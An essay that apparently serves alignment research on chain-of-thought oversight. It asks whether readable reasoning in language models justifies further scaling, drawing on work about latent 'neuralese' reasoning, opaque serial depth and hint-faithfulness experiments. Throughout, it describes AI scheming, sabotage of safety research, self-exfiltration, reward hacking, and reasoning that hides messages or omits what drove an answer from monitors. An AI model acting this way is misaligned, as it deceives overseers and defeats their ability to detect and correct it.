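# Whether legible text reasoning justifies continued scaling of frontier AI

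## Text reasoning, hidden reasoning and the rule in dispute

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which produce text one small piece at a time and write out their reasoning before answering hard problems. Developers can read this reasoning, which gives them one of their few ways to check what a model is doing. Researchers have also built small models that do part of their reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read directly. Some people who work on AI safety want a rule against such reasoning in frontier models (the most capable ones at any given time). The strictest version of the rule would halt frontier development once such reasoning appears. Even if the rule is a good one, it doesn't follow that developers may keep scaling, that is, training larger models with more computing power, as long as models still reason in text.

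### How a model reasons in text

A language model processes text as numbers. As Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* explains, software first splits the input into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters, and the model converts each token into a string of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings go through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers and feeds the next. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. The last layer outputs another string of numbers, the hidden state, from which the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

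Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts modern frontier models at roughly 100 layers, which limits how much a model can compute in one forward pass. A problem that needs many more sequential steps than that does not fit into a single pass. With chain of thought, the model writes intermediate results as text, and later passes continue from them. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, credits this technique with most of the advances in reasoning of the past two years. Companies adopted it because it made models better at their tasks, and its readability was a side effect of training on human writing.

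Why does the result have to go through text at all? *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, has a technical passage on this, which the forum post *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* reproduces. A later pass can look back at numbers that the model computed for earlier tokens, so the hidden work does not vanish when a token appears. But nothing computed in a late layer can get back into an early layer except by way of a token. A chain of dependent steps longer than the stack of layers must therefore surface as text somewhere along the way. (Researchers call the longest chain a system can run without surfacing its opaque serial depth.)

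### Reasoning that skips the text

Latent reasoning removes that bottleneck. The model carries its intermediate results from step to step as numbers for an extended stretch, without writing anything readable. People who worry about it mostly call it neuralese.

The usual example of hidden reasoning is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built it at Meta from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that was already very small by 2024 standards. GPT-2 normally ends a pass with a hidden state, uses it to choose one of about 50,000 tokens, and begins the next pass with that token's embedding. In Coconut's latent mode, the model skips the choice and uses the hidden state itself as the next input. One special token switches this mode on and another switches it off, after which the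 model goes back to writing text.

The way Hao and colleagues trained their model affects whether people can read its hidden reasoning. They began with worked solutions in English, replaced the first written step with hidden states, then the first two steps, and so on, and at each stage scored the model only on the text that remained. The training therefore rewarded hidden states for helping to predict the remaining text, not for matching the sentences they had replaced, so a hidden state may not correspond to any English sentence. Written chains tend to commit to one path early, but when the researchers made the model switch back to text partway through a problem, they found signs that one hidden state could hold several possible next steps at once, which the model then narrowed down.

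Quanta Magazine reports mixed results for Coconut. On one logic test, Coconut and a GPT-2 trained to write out its reasoning both scored 98.8%, but Coconut used about a tenth of the tokens. On another, which required choosing among many options, Coconut scored 97% to GPT-2's 77.5%. On elementary maths it scored lower, 34% to 43%. The model had only 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and later replications have also used small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduces Coconut on three models, the largest of them Qwen3-4B. These results show that latent reasoning can be built and can improve accuracy or efficiency on some tasks, but they don't establish that it would beat text reasoning in a frontier system.

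Hidden reasoning is attractive because a hidden state can store far more information than a token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as a single number stored at 16-bit precision. A hidden state contains thousands of such numbers. With 4,000 of them, it occupies 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times the token's maximum; *AI 2027* gives a ratio of potentially more than 1,000. I would not rely on the exact ratio, because storage space is not the same as useful content, and *Reflections on Neuralese* also expects the theoretical gap to shrink in practice. The 16.6-bit limit is also per token, so a chain of 10,000 tokens can hold up to 166,000 bits, which is ample room for both reasoning and hidden information.

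A high-bandwidth channel could in principle be readable, but at present people mostly don't know how to decode one. They can always find the word closest to a hidden state, but *Reflections on Neuralese* points out that the vectors are useful only for the information that would be lost by converting them into words, so this method misses the part that made the model better.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable

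People often confuse three properties that determine what a reader can learn from a chain of thought. A chain is legible if a human or another model can read and understand it. It is faithful if it states the factors that produced the answer. Monitorability is how reliably an overseer can detect a particular property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating, from the model's reasoning, its actions and any other available evidence.

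Suppose a company asks a model to choose between two suppliers, and the file contains an email showing that the manager favours supplier B. The model writes a page about prices, delivery times and guarantees and recommends B. Without the email, but with everything else unchanged, the model recommends A. The page is legible because anyone can follow it. It is also unfaithful, because it never mentions the email that determined the recommendation.

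Now suppose the model had written only "Manager wants B. Find a delivery argument." This leaves out how the model compared the prices, whether it considered A at all, and how it came to care about the manager's wishes. An overseer checking for favouritism could still detect it from this text, so the text is monitorable for her purpose even though it is incomplete. It would be useless for checking whether the model had misread the price table.

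So monitorability always concerns some particular aspect of a model's behavior. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) repeats a similar earlier definition, the degree to which overseers can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, and adds that they may also do this by looking at actions or at the network's internal activity. In the first supplier case, an overseer could have caught the bias by rerunning the task without the email, even though the text was unfaithful, but she would have had to suspect the email first. Text is valuable partly because it can point to things nobody thought of testing. *Monitoring Monitorability* has some evidence that text helps monitoring. When a weak monitor watched a strong model, access to the chain of thought improved the monitor's performance and increased what it gained from extra computing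 time. AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?* reports that some researchers now regard monitorability as enough, without complete faithfulness.

Legible reasoning matters most for detecting scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend while appearing to comply. A scheming model and an honest one can behave identically in every test, since behaving well under test is part of the scheme, but their written reasoning may show why each behaves well. Astral Codex Ten's essay, whose author also worked on *AI 2027*, gives a simple illustration. If an evil plot takes 1,000 layers of processing and the model can manage only 100 before it has to write something down, then about a tenth of the way through it has to put the plot in the scratchpad, where someone can catch it.

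The opening post of the forum debate *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues that current models still struggle to carry out sophisticated sabotage without discussing the details in their chain of thought, because such sabotage is hard enough to need extended reasoning and models are not yet good at controlling what they write. The post also argues that the most important argument in developers' risk reports now depends heavily on this. One commenter asks how anyone can still accept that argument after several serious incidents in which auditing and monitoring failed. Both could be right, because text that would expose a model does so only if somebody reads it in time. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), a position paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, calls chain-of-thought monitoring promising, concedes that it misses some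 misbehaviour, and recommends it alongside existing safety methods.

### A stop condition and a permission

An architecture trigger is a rule that halts development if a model's design allows extended latent reasoning. The condition concerns the design, so the rule applies whether or not anyone has seen the model misbehave. The rule specifies "extended" reasoning because every forward pass contains some hidden computation, and a ban on all of it would ban language models. "Development" can mean one model or the whole frontier. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* discusses the milder version, a promise not to train neuralese models. A halt to all frontier work is much more drastic, but the logic below is the same for both.

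The worry behind the trigger comes largely from *AI 2027*, which forecasts that neuralese would become worthwhile by April 2027. In its scenario, researchers can then no longer read a model's thoughts in the scratchpad. They have to ask the model for a summary of its thoughts or try to interpret the vectors with limited tools. *AI 2027* says that no leading company was known to have used neuralese in a frontier model as of April 2025. It suggests that the obstacle was probably inefficient training, because a model can learn from all the words of an ordinary sentence in parallel, whereas each neuralese vector has to be computed after the one before it. The question became urgent in September 2026, when reports about the design of OpenAI's Astra suggested a partial move toward neuralese.

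Three different claims tend to travel together in arguments about the trigger:

- Latent reasoning is a reason to halt.
- Text reasoning is necessary for scaling: no developer should scale without it.
- Text reasoning is sufficient for scaling: a developer whose models have it may go on.

The claims about halting and necessity are closely related. If latent reasoning always requires a halt, then anyone allowed to continue must not be using it. The claims are not equivalent, because a reason to halt can be outweighed, and a model can avoid latent reasoning and still write gibberish. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that advances in capability must not come at the expense of scrutability, which is close to the necessity claim but applies to scrutability in general.

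The rule "if latent, halt" does not imply "if not latent, continue". Inferring the second from the first is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. An airline that grounds any aircraft with a cracked wing has not cleared every aircraft with sound wings for take-off, as there are also engines and fuel to consider. Adding the claim that legible reasoning is necessary for continued scaling does not make it sufficient, just as sound wings are necessary for flight but an aircraft that has them may still lack fuel.

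In a more direct counterexample, a model reasons entirely in English and its chain of thought is faithful, but the overseers read in it a plan to sabotage the company's safety research. The trigger has not fired and the demand for text reasoning is satisfied, yet nobody would take this as permission to build a bigger version. Legible reasoning gives overseers information, and in this case the information is the reason to stop.

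I suspect the slip is easy to make because of how people use conditionals in ordinary talk. Someone who says "I'll stay in if it rains" usually means that she will go out if it doesn't. A developer that announces a single stop condition invites the same reading, and *AI 2027* may have encouraged it by conceding that its story would be more optimistic if the AIs that first automate AI research still thought in mostly faithful English. But the same passage names two ways of reaching a similar outcome without neuralese, both of which would count as text. Models might learn to think in artificial languages that people find hard to interpret, or companies might train the English chains to look nice, until models became adept at passing each other messages that seem harmless to a monitor.

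The inference holds only with a further premise, either that latent reasoning is the only thing that could justify a halt or that text reasoning reliably exposes everything else that could. The first is hard to believe. A model that helps a criminal exactly as instructed has no hidden intentions, and making its reasoning more legible will not make it harmless. The second is an empirical claim about what models write, and it has to hold for the next model as well as the present one, because scaling produces models different from those overseers have examined. OpenAI itself expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale.

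That leaves three positions to test. The first treats legibility as sufficient, so scaling may continue while frontier models reason in readable text. The second treats it as one of several required conditions, so losing it is grounds for stopping, but the other conditions must still be examined when it is present. The third holds that legibility has no bearing on whether to scale, either because text is too poor a guide to what a model will do, or because the decision should rest on whether overseers in fact catch dangerous behaviour, by whatever means.

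## Why a text-reasoning architecture brings long reasoning into view

The best reason to treat a model's architecture as evidence is that it is much harder to fake than behaviour. Behavioural tests are a poor way to find a scheming model, since a schemer behaves well in tests. But if the architecture leaves a model no way to reason at length except by writing, a developer knows before reading its output that any long plan has to pass through text.

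### The only way back down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives the standard version of the argument. Korbak and colleagues begin with the harms they fear most, such as a model sabotaging its developer's work or copying itself out of the company's computers unnoticed. These harms require planning, and planning requires working memory, a place to keep intermediate results so that later steps can build on them. The argument therefore depends on where a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier language models, can keep such results.

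We can picture the computation as a grid, with one column for each token and one row for each layer, the earliest layer at the bottom. Information moves up and to the right, and returns to the bottom only as a token. A cell that reads the numbers in earlier columns is one row above them, so each read uses up one of the remaining layers. When reasoning needs more sequential steps than there are layers, the model must therefore write intermediate results into the text.

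The limit applies to steps that must happen one after another. A single pass can still do a great deal of work in parallel. For example, enough helpers can add 1,024 prices in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs, and so on. There is usually no such shortcut for running a computer program by hand when each line uses the result of the line before.

Redwood Research, an organisation that works on AI safety, argues that the most worrying schemes require reasoning in which each step builds on the last. Its examples include setting up an unauthorised copy of a model inside the company and performing well in training to gain power later. A model could consider many strategies in parallel, but it would eventually have to work one out, revising as it went. That seems right for elaborate plots. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks are likely to require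 such reasoning, but they leave open whether the most serious harms in general require difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. For example, a model authorised to approve payments could approve a bad one without a long plan.

For tasks that need long serial reasoning, the architecture guarantees that the text carries some of the information the model is using, but not that anyone can understand it. Korbak and colleagues add that models learn to predict human writing before they learn anything else, and so tend to use words in their reasoning much as people do. They combine the two claims into the "externalized reasoning property", which holds that for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default humans can read it.

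The "must" comes from the architecture, whereas "by default" rests on observations of models so far. Korbak and colleagues admit that a model could in principle give its tokens entirely different meanings, which would defeat most monitoring, and that a chain of thought for a hard task could contain only the innocent part of the reasoning. For example, a model might need pages of working to plan a difficult database migration, but the choice to slip in a back door may be simple enough to fit inside one forward pass.

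### Having to write and happening to write

Models also write out reasoning when they don't need to. A capable model adding 17 and 25 may spell out the carrying, even though it would get 42 without doing so. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud and distinguish it from necessity, where the architecture requires the model to write its reasoning down. An overseer who relies on propensity is relying on a habit that training can change. A model might write differently if it learns that somebody reads its reasoning, or a penalty on long chains might teach it to leave out important steps.

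Much of the encouraging evidence comes from models that exploited flaws in their training tasks, or obeyed malicious instructions planted in a web page, and often revealed this in their reasoning with phrases such as "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this happened because the models needed to write out their reasoning and how much because they tended to. A good part was probably habit, since deciding to cheat hardly requires a long chain of reasoning.

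The architectural argument applies only where a model needs to think out loud. Where it doesn't, Korbak and colleagues hold that monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety", and they warn against a false sense of safety. They do not present readable reasoning as permission to scale. They recommend monitoring only alongside other methods, and they advise companies to weigh monitorability together with other safety evaluations, the performance of the monitors and estimates of how inclined the model is to misbehave. They would let a developer accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic improvement in the model's alignment (how well its goals match those its developers intend).

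### Measuring the longest hidden chain

"Sufficiently long" is vague, and comparing two designs requires a number. The number of layers is an unreliable measure because engineers don't agree on what a layer is. For example, it is unclear whether a step that only rescales values counts as one. An attention step, which uses information from earlier tokens, involves more dependent operations than a simple multiplication by weights, yet people may call each of them a layer.

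Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, borrow a better unit from the theory of computation. The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, rewrite the network as a circuit, which is a diagram of simple operations (gates) joined by wires, with no loops. A gate may combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger, or it may apply a smooth or piecewise smooth function to one number. Each gate adds 1 to the length of any path through it, and the depth of the circuit is its longest path from input to output. Since many circuits compute the same function, the depth of a network f is that of the shallowest one:

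Depth(f) = min over circuits C ( max over paths P in C ( length of P ) )

The size of the circuits in this minimum may grow only as a polynomial in the network's number of parameters. Without that limit, almost any computation would look shallow, because a circuit could store a huge table of every possible input and its answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark certain points in the circuit as interpretable and define the system's opaque serial depth as the longest stretch between one such point and the next. In an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens.

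They work through a tiny network by hand, with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1) and sets negative results to zero (1), for a depth of 2. In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds the products in pairs over two rounds (2) and sets negative results to zero (1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies and adds in the same way but doesn't set negative results to zero, so it has a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9.

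Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. For safety this is the useful direction, because the true depth may be lower and can't be higher. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds for Gemma 3, a family of Google models with published designs, where T is the number of tokens the model is processing:

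| Model | Layers | Upper bound | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Longer inputs add little depth, because attention combines information from all the tokens by the same pairwise method used for the prices. For the largest model, increasing the input from one token to 128,000 adds 340 to a depth of more than 11,000.

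Calculating depth by hand can take hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that produces a bound in seconds and overshoots the manual figures by about 28%. They tried it on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The program calculated a depth of 4,096 for this model, which had 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters active, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models likely have lower depth than dense ones. Part of the gap is due to their example having 28 layers, while Gemma 3 12B has 48.

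Other designs change which moves are possible on the grid. Some recurrent networks pass information from each token to the next within a layer, so a hidden chain can step right without climbing, and depth grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens. Coconut-style latent reasoning lets the chain return to the bottom row without becoming a token. If the hidden states don't count as interpretable, depth grows with the number of layers times the number of reasoning steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can give no bound in terms of layers, width and tokens for a model with a persistent memory that only it can read, and that it can process and rewrite across many sessions.

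Some theory also supports the idea that hard planning needs depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to results showing that, if certain widely believed conjectures are true, shallow circuits can't solve some problems that an ordinary step-by-step program solves efficiently. One such problem is planning a sequence of decisions when chance affects the outcomes. But the results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't give a depth below which a particular model is too shallow to plot.

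### What counts as text

The number depends heavily on which points count as interpretable, and no formal definition settles that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two approaches. One is to test whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what is stored at that point. The other is to ask how the model learned to produce that content. Training to imitate human writing or to please human readers makes the content more likely to be readable, while strong pressure towards anything else makes it less likely.

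Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the approach based on training into a fixed rule. Their version, NLS depth, comes from Redwood Research, and the letters stand for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated. A point in the computation breaks the hidden chain only if it meets these conditions:

- The model learned to produce its output there by training on material that people understand, which includes code and images as well as prose.
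- Nobody has since expanded the set of things it can output there. This excludes Coconut's hidden states, and also "abstract" chains of thought in newly invented tokens with no tie to human language.
- Nobody has rebuilt or trained the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data.

The last condition rules out a workaround. A developer could take a latent-reasoning model, train a converter to turn each hidden state into a long passage of English, and train another to turn the passage back into the hidden state. The transcript would be in English, but it would only encode the numbers in the hidden states. Sheffield and colleagues class this as deep hidden reasoning. They also clarify that training must not send fine-grained numerical corrections from later steps back through the tokens, as it does through Coconut's hidden states, because those corrections could make the content unrecognisable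 to people.

The two groups disagree about token superpositions, in which the model's next input is a weighted blend of several candidate tokens instead of a single one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the blend as interpretable because it is made of ordinary tokens and the model's training hasn't changed, whereas Sheffield and colleagues count it as opaque because the human text the model learned from contained no such blends. For a chain of 1,000 blended tokens, this judgement alone changes the depth by a factor of 1,000.

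NLS depth also has different rules for gates. A gate can be any function that takes two 32-bit values and returns one, and a circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. Several operations that DeepMind's rules count separately can therefore be combined into one gate. By combining operations and running some in parallel, Redwood Research reduced the depth of Gemma 3 1B to 1,954, compared with DeepMind's bound of 4,490. A model's depth depends on the rules used, so depth figures should be compared only under the same rules.

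### A worked example

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula, with L for the number of layers, d for the hidden size (how many numbers represent each token inside the network) and S for the length of the sequence in tokens:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. The logarithms come from adding long lists of numbers in pairs. Each layer does this four times over lists whose length depends on the hidden size, and looking back over earlier tokens adds log₂ S. The 17 covers the rest, assuming typical proportions: 7 for comparing tokens in groups of about 128 numbers, 2 because one part of each layer is usually four times as wide as the others, and 8 for small operations. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976, close to the 1,954 from the detailed calculation.

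In a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 (2¹³) and a sequence of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 to the model's depth. The total depth is 60 × 86 = 5,160.

That figure applies to the whole task, however long the model writes, because the count restarts at every token. Summarising its notes in text or exchanging written messages with other models doesn't increase it either. The following table compares the example with two designs that hide more of their reasoning and with the highest value among open-source models.

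| System | Calculation | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, reasoning in text | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| Ceiling among open-source text-reasoning models | reported by Sheffield and colleagues | 17,000 |
| The same 60 layers, looped four times per token | 4 × 5,160 | 20,640 |
| The same 60 layers, 1,000 latent steps | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

With four loops, this fairly ordinary model is slightly deeper than any open-source model that reasons in text. The designs of the leading commercial models are secret, but Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any that reason in text had a depth above about 34,000, twice the open-source maximum. Looping alone is therefore hard to classify. A developer could replace 120 layers with 60 layers run twice, which leaves the depth at 10,320, or could keep adding loops, which increases it.

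A thousand latent steps are another matter, at about 300 times the open-source ceiling. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* explains the difference in mechanism. A looped model works longer on each token, but in the basic design it passes no more hidden state between tokens than an ordinary transformer does. At some number of loops, further work on the same token presumably stops helping. Latent reasoning can carry a hidden chain across a whole task. (Some looped designs share stored numbers between loops in a way that removes this limit.)

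A readable transcript does not show which case applies. Some proposed models write ordinary tokens while also passing hidden states from one step to the next, and Sheffield and colleagues assign these models the full depth of the hidden path. The architectural argument works only if text is the only way long reasoning can continue, so it does not apply to models that also have a hidden channel.

The formula is encouraging for continued scaling of ordinary transformers because making them wider adds little depth. Doubling the example's hidden size roughly quadruples the parameters in its layers but adds only 4 to each layer's depth, so the total depth rises from 5,160 to 5,400. Only adding layers makes a large difference. Across open models, Redwood Research found that depth has grown with roughly the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If those parameters grow with the square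 root of training compute, as they would under a common scaling rule, depth grows with the eighth root of compute. At the historical rate of fivefold growth in compute a year, depth would rise about 22% a year and double every three to four years. A hundredfold increase in compute would raise the example's depth by a factor of about 1.8, to roughly 9,200, still well below today's open-source maximum. These projections extrapolate from a fitted curve, and Redwood thinks the best designs might deepen somewhat faster.

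### Garbled text and unused depth

Suppose later training makes the example model's reasoning impossible for anyone to follow. Its NLS depth is still 5,160, because the model learned its tokens from human material. Such tokens don't count as opaque, even if ordinary reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful results) or penalties on long reasoning make the text illegible. If they did count as opaque, a chain of 10,000 of them would have a depth of 51.6 million.

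Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately. They wanted a number that developers could calculate before training, from the design, the training recipe and the intended use, but nobody knows in advance how readable a model's reasoning will be. Developers can therefore use the number to decide which models to build, and Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends it as a "minimally-invasive proxy" that companies could report. Sheffield and colleagues considered also requiring the text to stay legible. They weakly rejected the idea, partly because it would give companies a reason to train the reasoning to look like clean English, which could make it less honest or make dishonesty harder to notice.

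The choice is reasonable for a measure of architecture, but it means that a low NLS depth can't show that a model's reasoning is readable. The definition assumes that the text is still a usable checkpoint after ordinary training, and checking that assumption requires examining what the trained model writes. Where the training data came from can matter too. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a shallow model trained on a deep model's outputs might inherit skills it would not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought.

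Depth also doesn't show how much a model can do within it, so the number can overstate the danger. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, runs two repetitive balancing calculations in each of its 61 layers. Each calculation adds 100 to the depth, for 12,200 in all, and leaving them out makes the longest path 25% shorter. But each handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so Redwood Research concludes that it can't support dangerous hidden thinking and regards the high score as a flaw in the definition.

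Even depth that could support reasoning may go unused. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) argues that a looped model can in principle absorb a substantial part of a written chain of thought into its hidden loops, but that it may have trouble learning the hidden steps because training it to predict the next token gives it no direct guidance on them. Researchers still have to test models to find out what they can do without writing out their reasoning.

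A model's hidden ability can also grow while its NLS depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a method that trains a model to do several steps of its written reasoning inside a single forward pass. The network gets no new layers and no new kind of output, so its NLS depth doesn't change, but an overseer can no longer read those steps in the text.

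## Reasoning text that leaves out what drove the answer

A model can leave something important out of its written reasoning without being specially trained to, as the model in the supplier example did with the manager's email. To measure how often this happens, researchers plant something like the email and check whether the model mentions it.

### The hint experiment

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the usual version of the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. It has four steps:

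1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, say C.
3. If the answer changes to C, count the hint as having influenced the model. Otherwise, set the case aside.
4. Check whether the reasoning from the second run acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. If hints change 200 answers and the model acknowledges the hint in 50 of them, the rate is 25%. Step 3 usually discards most of the data. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* found that models kept their correct answer in 67–76% of cases, and many failed to mention the hint in those cases too.

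*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach of comparing questions that were alike except for one biasing feature, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the feature affected the models' final answers, but none of the written explanations mentioned it. The explanations therefore left out at least part of why the answers changed.

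Models in 2023 mostly reasoned in text because a prompt told them to, but developers train later models specifically to reason at length. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains that this training treats the written chain largely as a working part of the computation and adjusts it according to whether it leads to a rewarded answer. One might therefore expect these models to write down more of what drives their answers.

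*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether two reasoning models disclosed the hints that influenced their answers. It used six kinds of hint and questions from MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). As Young reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so the omissions weren't simply due to a lack of space.

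The Anthropic researchers also tested whether more training would make a model's reasoning more faithful. *AI CoT reasoning is often unfaithful*, a commentary on their paper, describes the hope that if faithful reasoning helps a model find the right answer, rewarding right answers will encourage it. Disclosure improved at first, then levelled off. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to make a model rely more on hints, so that it learned to earn its reward from the hint instead of by solving the problem. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developers did not intend. The model mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) points out that this happened without any training against a monitor, and summarises the Anthropic paper as concluding that monitoring can flag bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

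Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a hint drove a particular answer, and she finds no mention of one in the reasoning. If the model discloses such hints 25% of the time, her estimate should fall only to about 7.7%, but if it discloses them 90% of the time, it should fall to about 1.1%. The absence of a mention is therefore reassuring only if the model usually discloses hints, although an explicit mention would be strong evidence in either case.

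### How much the result depends on the test

Young found much higher disclosure than Anthropic did. Across 10,276 influenced answers, the 12 models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The type of hint also mattered:

| What the hint claims | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
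| Data tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this letter | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge (a language model that grades the transcripts) used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The grading method can change the result substantially. For the professor hint, the main judge put disclosure at 53.9%, while a second method that started with a keyword search put it at 97.3%. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor's opinion, whereas the main judge checked whether the reasoning depended on it. So a disclosure rate means little unless the hints and the judge are fixed, and 25% and 70% could both fairly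 describe similar behaviour.

One comparison in Young's data is more favourable to written reasoning. He searched for hint-related keywords in the models' reasoning and in their final answers to users. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained such words, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Keywords are a crude measure, but an overseer who could see only the final answers would clearly miss a lot.

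Most hint experiments put the hint in the user's message, but a model working as an agent also gets information from emails, documents and other material it retrieves with tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether where the information appears changes what models disclose. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model can learn whether the user is liberal or conservative. The researchers put this information either in the user's message or in a tool result. They gave it either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as an email chain, from which the model had to infer the user's views.

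The researchers required the reasoning to record the decision to tailor the answer to the user's politics, not just mention those politics. All 15 open-weight models met this standard less often when the information came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. Averaged over summaries and raw material, the gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The researchers then had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, try to detect the tailoring from transcripts. Access to the chain of thought detectably helped it only when the information was in the user's message. This is worrying because developers would most like to rely on monitoring in long agentic tasks. Hint tests that use only the user's message probably overstate how often models' reasoning reveals what drove their answers in such work.

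### Omission and concealment

None of these results shows that a model was trying to deceive anyone. A model may leave something out to hide it from the reader, or because writing it down would not have helped with the task. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that the second explanation fits most hint experiments. Models write down intermediate results because later steps need them, but a hint such as a professor's opinion is already in the prompt, and repeating it usually adds nothing. Models do often mention a hint when they are reconsidering an answer, where it is useful.

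In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a related objection. They argue that a written explanation has to compress a computation in which many things happen in parallel, so a missing hint may mean that the explanation is incomplete, not that it is false. They took chains that failed the hint test and replaced the whole text with three dots. If the answer then changed, the text must have influenced it. For one small Llama model, the answer changed for roughly 20–40% of the chains that had left out a professor's hint, though the figure was mostly below 20% for the other two models.

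They also asked how often at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. If a model produces n chains that follow the hint, and c of them mention it, the chance of finding at least one mention among k chains drawn at random is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over the questions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With 16 attempts, this came close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that the model was willing to mention the hint but often didn't get round to it. That may be right, but it doesn't help an overseer much. If each chain independently had a 13.4% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would already produce at least one mention 90% of the time. An overseer normally reads the one chain that led to the action, and would miss the hint about six times in seven. For hints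 in data tags or visual patterns, extra attempts made little difference.

A hint that the reasoning never mentions can also affect the answer through the text. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* examines chains in which a 14-billion-parameter model followed a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it. The opening sentences of these chains were copied into a new prompt that contained the question but no hint, and the model continued from there. The more sentences were copied, the more often it reached the wrong answer. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices, such as which facts to bring up and whether to recheck a doubtful step. In informal tests, even frontier models that could easily answer the question on their own often accepted the slanted reasoning. The text can therefore be part of the computation without showing a reader why the model reached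 its answer.

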